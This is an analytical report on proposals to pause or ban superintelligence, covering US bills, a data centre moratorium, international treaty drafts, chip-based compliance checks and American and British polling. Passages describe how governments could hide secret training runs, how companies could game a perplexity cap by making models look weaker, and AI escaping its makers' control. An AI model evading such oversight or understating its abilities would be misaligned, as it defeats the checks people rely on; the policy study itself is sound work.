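Some people who want Congress to act on superintelligence do not support this bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, criticized the bill more strongly in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but he opposed a permanent ban by one country,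 which he thought would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also thought the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure AI ability, and too focused on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones. Marcus was responding to the September 3 summary, so his complaint about measurement applies to the looser definition.

Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Under that wording, narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier could continue. Developers could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could keep those systems under control. This would give companies a reason to work on safety, because they could earn permission without an act of Congress.

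In the short run, though, Aguirre's condition might stop as much work as the ban would. Like licensing, it lacks an agreed safety test, so an honest authority would have to keep refusing approval until someone invented one. The two approaches would differ in effect only later, if researchers found convincing evidence of safety and Congress was slow to respond.

Before the midterms, the Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won the House, but the bill would still need to pass the Senate and be signed by the president, who told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

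### Limiting buildings instead of models

Sanders had already tried another approach in March with his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including projects already under way. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it with him. The bill would cover any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It would also cover sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either the dense power supply or the liquid cooling that AI chips typically need.

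To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that do all of the following:

- make the federal government review and approve AI products before release
- prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public
- ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- let affected communities approve or reject each project
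- deny the projects government subsidies and require union jobs.

One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. If Congress agreed on product approval but not on union jobs, it could not lift the moratorium under these terms, although it could still repeal the whole act.

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would pause only construction, though a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Companies could keep training and releasing models at their existing sites, which are large. A site at the bill's 20-megawatt limit can power about 14,000 chips if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those chips could reach the superintelligence bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about eight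 days, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in less than three months. In practice it would take perhaps two or three times as long, because chips rarely run at full speed.

The moratorium would matter more over several years. Companies would have to divide a nearly fixed supply of American computing power between training new models and serving customers, though they could still improve their methods and build data centres abroad. The moratorium would hold back harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones, since a data centre used to read medical scans can look much the same from outside as one used to train a frontier model.

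A limit on data centre construction is much easier to enforce than a limit on AI abilities, because an inspector can see a construction site, while experts testing the same model can disagree about whether it "deceives humans". Under the data centre bill, the Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fine or prison term for a company that builds anyway, so it is detailed but not fully concrete by the definition used here. It also appeals to people with no interest in superintelligence, such as residents worried about electricity costs, and local campaigns have made similar demands.

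### International proposals

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a treaty that would halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Large training runs and releases would need approval from an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Work on narrow systems, such as ones that look for cancer in scans, could continue.

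The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, published a far more detailed draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and monitor smaller runs down to 10²². They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The halt would last until AI development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe.

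The ban on research is the most troubling part of MIRI's draft treaty. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same computing power, so a fixed limit on operations weakens as methods improve. If efficiency doubled every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after three years what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today. Governments can respond by repeatedly lowering the limit, until it covers ordinary university work, or by restricting the research itself. Restricting research means telling scientists which ideas they may not pursue, and it is hard to enforce because algorithms can easily be shared by email.

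*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the London campaign group ControlAI, aims first to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would ban AI that improves other AI or can break out of its environment, and they would license large training runs. They would then build international institutions to keep the rules in force, and only afterward work on safe ways to use far more powerful AI. Twenty years is long enough to set up these institutions but too long for any current government to promise. The early bans resemble the precursor list in the American bill and raise the same problem of deciding when a model has a banned capability.

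The British government's proposed Manchester Compact is much milder. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned of a possible tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office did not propose a pause or a computing limit. The Compact is still a set of principles rather than a bill, and a country could probably sign it without slowing any company down. It may therefore be the only one of these proposals that many governments would sign soon.

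### Checking compliance

A government will not stop its own companies for long if it suspects that a rival is cheating. Like export controls, most plans for catching cheats focus on chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them. Under MIRI's draft, countries would track new chips from the factory and move existing ones into monitored sites. These rules would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, 16 such chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so someone hiding a smaller cluster could make little progress with training.

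Large data centres are hard to hide because they need power lines, cooling equipment and extensive construction, much of which satellites can photograph. But a photograph can't show whether the chips inside are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what developers are training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would give inspectors a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at different stages. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints from a random sample of chips with the declared runs. They would also repeat short stretches of training to check that the record was genuine. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would suggest a secret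 training run.

The sample does not need to be large. If 1% of a country's chips had taken part in a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about. A government could cheat by buying smuggled chips and keeping its secret cluster off the list. Inspectors would then have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and electricity records, as they do with secret nuclear sites.

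Close inspection of a data centre could also expose an honest country's trade secrets or military work, so governments would want equipment that can prove what a chip did without revealing anything else. Engineers have designs for such equipment, but no country has tested it on the scale a treaty would need.

### Limits proposed by the companies

On November 30, the same day as Burnham's announcement, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to stop at each limit until it showed that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web, the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

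A limit of this kind needs a measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct words in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

Suppose a model reads a four-word passage and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below.

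Perplexity is an attractive measure because it gives one number for any language model and avoids arguments about which tasks count. As perplexity has fallen over the years, models have also become more capable. But it does not show how a model's ability compares with a human's. People are much worse than language models at guessing the next word, so models passed humans on this measure long before they could do most human jobs.

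Anthropic replied within a week with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and warned that it is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and getting rewards for success. This training can make a model far better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay at the agreed perplexity while its models became more dangerous.

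A ceiling is especially easy to game because a company would want its model to look worse than it is, which takes no skill, whereas cheating on most benchmarks means making a model look better. The company could report results from a weaker version or choose a passage that the model predicts poorly. An outside evaluator with access to the real model could prevent the crudest tricks, but this wouldn't resolve Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning. Perplexity might work as one of several warning signs, alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities.

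An agreement between companies also binds only those that join. A new competitor, or a foreign one, could ignore it.

### Would other countries continue?

The main objection to a national halt is that it would not stop other countries. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". On this view, an American pause would give China the most powerful technology in history and the power to decide how safe it is. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

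Supporters of a halt often reply that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. If a superintelligence would escape its makers' control, it makes little difference to Americans whether it was built in California or Beijing. This is a good argument for a treaty, since both countries would be better off if neither built it, but a weaker argument for the United States stopping alone. If China would build the system anyway, an American halt would not prevent the disaster, and it would give up the chance that the American version would be controllable.

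A pause by the United States alone makes more sense if it also slows foreign developers. It might, because they learn from American models and research, and many want American chips. A pause could also show other governments that the United States was serious. Trump says the country is leading China "by a lot", and if so, it could stop for a while without losing its lead. But a lead of a few months would not last through a pause of two or three years.

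Another option is to make the halt conditional. The findings in S. 4214 quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had also paused. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. These promises are easy to make while no such agreement exists, but they give negotiators something to hold the companies to. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has asked for a more modest deal with China on inspections and basic safety standards, which could build the trust that a larger agreement needs.

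Both of Sanders's bills would restrict AI in the United States before other countries agree to do the same. The superintelligence bill would start the American pause and direct the government to seek agreements abroad. The data centre bill would use chips as leverage, banning exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without laws comparable to the ones that would end the American moratorium. Those laws must cover union jobs and community vetoes as well as safety reviews, so at first the ban would apply to almost every country, including close allies. Some countries might pass similar laws to get the chips, but others would have a strong reason to buy from China.

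## How much support does each policy have?

Most Americans support nearly every AI safety policy that pollsters describe to them. In 2026 polls, rules that let AI development continue, such as safety tests and published results, usually had 60% to 90% support. Fewer people supported halting development, and the share depended heavily on which other options the poll offered.

The polls differ in who ran them and why. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on September 30 and covered US adults. The polling company Verasight paid for its own survey of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, reported in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). In October, MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported a survey of voters that Harris conducted for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered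 voters in late September, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

Two other sponsors want stricter rules. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 and published the results as *AI Toplines* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Such sponsors can still produce honest figures, but they choose the questions and the wording.

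| Policy | Question | Support | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Make companies meet "independent safety standards", even if this slows development | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Published test results | Make companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" | 89% | Verasight |
| Outside review | Require third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% | Verasight |
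| Power to block | Let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk | 80% | Verasight |
| Testing bill | Make companies test the most powerful systems before release | 71% | AIPI |
| Off switch | Guarantee an "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 86% | AIPI |
| Whistleblowers | Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | 69% | AIPI |
| Export controls | Limit the sharing of AI software and hardware with adversary nations | 64% | AIPI |
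| Shared standards | Work with other countries on safety standards for advanced AI | 55% | AIPI |
| Regulator | Have a bipartisan government agency regulate AI | 74% | MediaPost |
| Slowing down | Slow development (one of four options) | 47% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Pause | Stop until safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Pause | Pause immediately until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds | Future of Life Institute |
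| Conditional limit on superintelligence | Build nothing smarter than humans until companies can show control | 82% | AIPI |
| No superintelligence | Oppose companies building it | 58% | Mousicos |

### Tests, standards and disclosure

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, only 9% of Americans opposed independent safety standards. The word "independent" may have reduced opposition, because 74% also said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Verasight survey, 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves mainly served the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protected the public.

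Verasight's 89% figures look too high. Supporters and opponents add up to 100%, so nobody counted as unsure. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in safety disputes and allowed "not sure" as an answer, 35% chose it, 49% chose the government and 16% chose the AI companies. AIPI let people say they were unsure about its testing bill, and 16% did. Excluding them raises support for the bill from 71% to 85%, so much of the difference between the two polls may come from how the pollsters counted people with no opinion.

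The 71% also doesn't directly measure support for S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. The AIPI question described a law under which companies would conduct the tests, whereas S. 2938 would have the federal government run them. Support fell to 59% when the same voters considered testing by government experts. However, that question included a warning about government influence over private firms, which may have lowered support more than the policy did.

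In an October 2025 survey of 2,000 adults by Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, 76% said companies should be "required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". Taken literally, that requirement would stop every release, because there is no agreed test of safety. Most respondents probably didn't intend that and were thinking of something like a crash test.

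### Off switches, whistleblowers and foreign policy

The off switch is very popular, but AIPI's question made it easy to support. Voters agreed or disagreed with a single sentence that did not mention who would use the switch, on what evidence or with what downsides. AIPI's questions about testing, whistleblowers and export controls each included an argument against the policy, so the off switch could score higher than those policies without being more popular.

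The whistleblower question unusually named a real bill and its Republican and Democratic sponsors. Only 14% opposed whistleblower protection. Shared international standards did worst of the policies that AIPI presented with arguments on both sides, with 26% opposed. The argument against them was that they could allow foreign influence over American companies and that China might carry on without restrictions.

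### Who should do the regulating

Although 74% support a bipartisan agency, Americans do not agree on who should regulate AI. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported in December 2025 that 8 in 10 voters favoured careful AI development but largely disagreed on who should regulate it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) found that in February and March 2026, 52% of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and a third were not sure.

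A bipartisan body may appeal to people mainly because they distrust both parties. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 and found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

Both sides of the preemption debate can cite the AIPI poll. Half of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% would let states set their own rules with no such limit, and 16% would not let states regulate at all. So 70% would leave state laws alone for now, but only a fifth clearly want states to keep their powers after Congress acts. Voters weren't asked whether a weak federal law should override a stronger state one, which is what Congress is debating.

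### Slowing down, pausing and banning

In the AP-NORC survey, 64% of Americans thought AI was moving too quickly and 8% thought it was moving too slowly. More people in the Quinnipiac University Poll wanted US companies to slow AI development than to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) also concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

The Future of Life Institute nevertheless found about twice as much support for a pause as Quinnipiac did, even though its condition was stricter, since proving that AI is safe is harder than evaluating whether it is. The most likely explanation is that Quinnipiac offered four options, and many people who would accept a pause prefer a slowdown. The institute's figures support this explanation. Nearly three-quarters of its respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third of respondents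 must have supported both that and a pause. A campaigner can fairly claim that most Americans would accept a pause, but not that it is their first choice.

Bryson Gillette defined superintelligence for voters as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos reported that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Someone who opposes building superintelligence does not necessarily support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which lists banned traits and includes prison terms.

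The AIPI statement, which 82% agreed with, set a condition rather than a permanent ban. The statement's wording is close to Anthony Aguirre's proposal, but it would also fit the limits that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested. When AIPI asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and mandatory guardrails, two-thirds chose guardrails.

Opposition to data centres is growing quickly. In June and July, 61% of the 1,320 adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey opposed new ones in their area, up from 49% in late winter. Most respondents took part both times, so a change in the sample can't explain the rise. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely moved over the same months, from 65% to 68%. Because the data centre question was about respondents' own area, the result is weak evidence of support for the national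 moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want. Someone who objects to a data centre nearby may be happy to see it built in another state.

### The seven-country experiment

The best evidence on other countries comes from Lundgren and Tallberg, who gave people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States the same choices. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 adults in each country in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents read about the benefits and risks of using AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, then compared proposals for governing these uses.

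Proposals that favored safety won about 56% of the time and those that favored innovation about 44% (their marginal means), which gives the 12-point gap. The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large. Government rules won about 51.5% of the time and private rules 48.5%, and the figures for international and national rules were similar. When two paired proposals differed on one of these two features, the one with the more popular version won only about 53% of the time. The preference for safety is clear, but the other two preferences are so slight that almost any other detail of a law could outweigh them.

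The averages also hide differences between countries:

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Brazil | Safety, less strongly | Firms, slightly | International |
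| South Africa | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |

Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but a gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if they had no preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth from technology. For Brazil and South Africa, they cite research showing that people are more open to private rules where the state is less able to govern complex technology.

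The last column of the table shows that the United States and China are the only two countries where people did not prefer international rules. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty, because MIRI's draft agreement needs those two countries to lead it. However, a Chinese respondent who prefers a national law to an international one might still accept a treaty if the government proposed it.

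The preference for safety was steady across all three uses of AI, but other preferences varied with the use. People had no clear preference between government and private rules for the workplace, and they supported international rules most strongly for warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about frontier models, and a respondent who chose safety in policing may have been worried about wrongful arrests, so the results apply to superintelligence only by analogy.

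Their paper concludes that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and market-led rules, is out of step with American opinion. The experiment supports this on two of its three features. On the third, Americans were indifferent, so Washington's preference for national rules doesn't conflict with public opinion.

### Britain

British opinion looks much like American opinion. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, reports on a December 2025 survey of about 2,800 adults. In that survey, 65% said AI was developing too fast and 2% said too slowly. Asked to choose between stronger laws and voluntary industry guidelines, 85% chose stronger laws and 10% chose guidelines. The survey gave no figure for people who thought existing law was about right, so some of the 85% may have chosen stronger laws only because they didn't want to trust companies.

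According to the report, its 85% figure continues a rise in support for AI regulation, and question wording doesn't explain the rise. The earlier increase, from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024–25, is well supported because both figures come from the same survey series, run by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. But the 72% and 85% figures come from different surveys with different questions, so the gap between them might not reflect any change in opinion.

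People who want the British government to act also doubt that it can. Four in five distrust its ability to control AI, and nearly half do not trust it at all. *What the UK public thinks about AI* also reports opinions on six policy choices, including copyright, children's safety and digital identity. On the four choices where opinion was clearest, three to seven times as many people favoured regulation as opposed it. The public split almost evenly on sharing National Health Service data with technology companies. None of the six choices was about pausing frontier AI or banning superintelligence.

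### Party, age and sex

Democrats and Republicans differ little in their support for specific policies and much more in their views of the current state of AI and its regulation. In the AIPI poll, 72% of both parties supported the testing bill. The off switch had the support of 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 80% of Democrats and only 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The AP-NORC figures for "too fast" show a similar gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

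One likely reason is that the president is a Republican, so a question about whether the government has done enough is partly a question about Donald Trump. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapprove of how he has handled AI. A question about a future testing law gives people less reason to defend or attack him.

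Republicans and Democrats may agree slightly less on testing than the AIPI poll suggests. It had about 350 supporters of each party, and after allowing for weighting, sampling error could hide a difference of up to about 9 points. The parties also differ on foreign policy. More Republicans than Democrats supported export controls (72% to 61%), while more Democrats supported shared international standards (55% to 49%). Ortutay and Sanders reported that Republicans were more likely to stress competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to stress the environment.

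In the seven-country study, people's left-right politics made no difference to which rules they preferred. How risky they thought AI was mattered much more. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that highly educated, high-income people in professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety and more on government authority than everyone else. Most legislators belong to this group and spend much of their time with others in it, so they may underestimate how much other voters care about safety.

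The effect of age varies by question. Younger Americans are more alarmed about AI's speed, and 70% of those under 30 oppose new data centres in their area, compared with 57% of those 65 and over. But 63% of older Americans strongly support publishing test results, compared with 47% of those under 30, according to Verasight. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 74% of the youngest adults and 70% of the oldest think government has done too little, a difference well within sampling error. In Britain, worry about AI rises from 63% among 18- to 24-year-olds to 78% among people 55 and over, with a dip between 35 and 44.

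Women are more worried about AI than men are, but they are not clearly more supportive of regulation. In *What the UK public thinks about AI*, women were 10 points more likely than men to be concerned and about half as likely to be excited. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between gender and agreement that AI needs regulating, though agreement rose with age, education and income.

### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

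AI is still a low priority for most voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI ranked last out of 13 issues they said they cared about. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had targeted during his failed run for Congress, commissioned the poll. The result is more believable because such a group would surely have preferred to see AI near the top. Half of the same voters said AI was moving too fast.

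AI wasn't a deciding issue in the November midterm elections either. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including immigration, health care and AI.

Rankings like these probably understate AI's importance somewhat, because people experience it through other issues. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who feared that self-driving trucks would take his job. If a pollster asked him to name the country's biggest problem, he might well say "the economy". Data centres had also become prominent in several major races before the midterms, and voters with no opinion about superintelligence can still base their vote on local electricity bills or noise.

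Three-quarters of voters in the AIPI poll expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't mean it will influence their own votes.

*What the UK public thinks about AI* argues that worry about AI is already changing British elections, because people who have left the Labour Party since 2024 are more worried than those who stayed. The survey can't show whether they became worried before or after they left. Voters who lose faith in the government may become gloomy about everything it does, including its handling of AI. The report also accepts that AI is not the only cause of the shift.

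### Policies with little or no polling

Polls document support for broad ideas such as testing and disclosure much better than support for the details legislators are debating. The June polls came too early to cover the FRONTIER Act or the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The autumn polls mostly covered pace, trust and general principles.

None of these pollsters asked whether companies should be able to choose and pay their own auditors, or whether the government should cap the computing power used to train a model. They also didn't ask about restricting AI research, letting foreign inspectors into data centres, or taking existing models off the market. These last three measures would burden people most in a halt, so high support for milder rules is a poor guide to how the public would react to them.

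Pollsters have also paid little attention to liability. The closest question is an AIPI forced choice in which one option held users responsible for illegal activity and also left AI systems unregulated. Only 8% chose it, but those who didn't may have objected to either part. Support for a federal power to block risky systems is also not the same as support for licensing, because a licence would require the company to wait for permission even if nobody had found a risk.

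Some of these gaps would be hard to fill with an ordinary poll. Few people have considered whether a company should have 72 hours or 15 days to report a safety incident, so many would guess if a pollster asked them.

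## Does support survive different wording, costs and counterarguments?

A policy can lose supporters when people hear what it would cost, who objects to it or what the government could do instead. Pollsters have tested all three with AI safety policies. Rules that would let companies keep building AI usually still have more supporters than opponents, though sometimes by a much smaller margin. A ban can lose most of its support when people can choose milder rules instead.

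### Guardrails, a ban or nothing

In June 2026 AIPI presented 1,007 likely voters with three approaches to AI, two at a time. "No regulation" would make users solely responsible for illegal activity. "Regulatory guardrails" would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. The "ban" would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe.

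| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or a temporary ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |

Detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) show that the whole sample answered all three questions. Since 63% chose the ban over no regulation but only 21% chose it over guardrails, at least 42% of voters backed the ban in one question but not the other.

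As with a pause, many more people would accept a ban than would choose it first. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% similarly, as a rejection of the unregulated option more than a call for a ban.

People were also more likely to choose no regulation when the alternative was the ban (17%) than when it was guardrails (8%). Among Republicans, the figures were 24% and 9%. A campaign for a ban may therefore lead some people who would have accepted guardrails to oppose it.

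However, the wording made the guardrails sound more reliable than they are. AIPI said they would include preventing AI from evading human control or being used to create biological weapons, but no developer can currently guarantee that it can prevent either. A voter could reasonably take the question to mean that the guardrails would work, and someone who doubted that might have preferred the ban.

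The AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) three central questions included no argument against guardrails, such as slower progress or red tape, although the institute writes that they presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". When AIPI did mention objections to government oversight, 59% to 71% of voters still chose or supported oversight. Those figures are a better guide than the 78% to how much support oversight would have in a real debate.

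A ban looks even less popular when people can choose from a longer list of alternatives. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in early June and let them choose more than one policy. The most popular, at 40%, was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend. Only 18% chose banning the use of AI, and 9% chose doing nothing. Banning the use of AI is a much harsher measure than AIPI's ban on more powerful systems.

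### The same ban with two alternatives

AIPI's data centre questions kept the wording of the ban the same and changed the alternative, which isolates the alternative's effect on support. When the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose to keep new ones out of their community and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative came with guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails. Democrats split evenly, at 44% each, while Republicans preferred guardrails by 54% to 29%.

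The AI Policy Institute says it showed different versions of some questions to separate random groups, but its tables give the full 1,007 respondents for both data centre questions. Because the same people answered both, differences between groups can't explain the fall, and at least 19% of voters stopped choosing the ban when the alternative changed.

However, the pollster asked the same people twice. They had already answered several questions about guardrails and could see what the pollster was comparing, so some may have changed their answer because the survey seemed to invite it. A split sample would have avoided this problem.

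It is also unclear which guardrails won people over. AIPI's list ranged from protections against extreme risks to retraining for workers, but it did not cover electricity bills, water or noise, which are common complaints about data centres. The 57% support for the ban was probably close to voters' ordinary view, rather than just a rejection of unregulated AI, and the offer of guardrails probably moved some of them away from that view. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found about the same level of opposition, 61%, when it asked people only whether they supported or opposed a local data centre.

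The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) overstates the result. It says a data centre draws "majority support" once it has guardrails, but only 47% chose guardrails over a ban. Voters did prefer regulated data centres to unregulated ones by 73% to 6%, though those who wanted no data centre could only answer "not sure".

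### Slower progress and the race with China

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development in return for safety. In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant reducing the rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported that 80% wanted to keep the rules and 9% wanted speed. Among Republicans, 79% wanted to keep the rules.

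Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, so the result is unlikely to reflect a sponsor's wish for strict rules. But the question asked about "maintaining" rules without saying which ones. People who dislike change or believed the country already had strong AI laws could have picked that answer.

Falling behind China is harder to accept. In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*). Republicans were less keen on regulation than other voters, but more of them favoured it than opposed it. The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters want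 both safety and the lead, but mostly choose safety when the two conflict.

Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) found a closer split. It asked in March whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% and strict rules for 33%, while 23% were not sure. The question compared two risks, so it doesn't directly measure support for a law. Someone more worried about China taking the lead could still want companies to test their models.

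*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and possibly falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, a plurality considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater danger than rapid development at home. The group concluded that the Chinese threat could "soften" support for restrictions, although only a minority wanted rapid development.

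People seem to consider control of AI far more important than competing with China when they don't have to choose between them. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. But responses to the forced-choice questions suggest that the threat of China leading in AI shrinks the majority for safety considerably, and with some wordings removes it.

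All of these costs fall on the country or on AI companies. None of the questions involved people paying more for a service, giving up a chatbot they use or waiting longer for a new medicine.

### Agreement bias, instant opinions and sponsors

Some support comes from agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a survey statement whatever it says. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated this in an American experiment in the 1970s. They asked one group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, and another group whether they agreed that social conditions were more to blame. A majority of each group agreed.

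AIPI used this agree-or-disagree format for its three most popular ideas, including the statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control. 82% of respondents agreed with that statement. If 15% would have agreed with anything, the remaining 67% meant it, and they would be about 79% of the respondents who were paying attention to the content. Agreement bias probably inflated the figure, but it would have to be enormous to account for the whole majority. AIPI could measure the bias by asking half its sample about the opposite statement.

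Another of the three statements combines two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. The 84% who agreed might include people who believe the risk is serious but distrust Congress, or who doubt the risk but think Congress should look into it.

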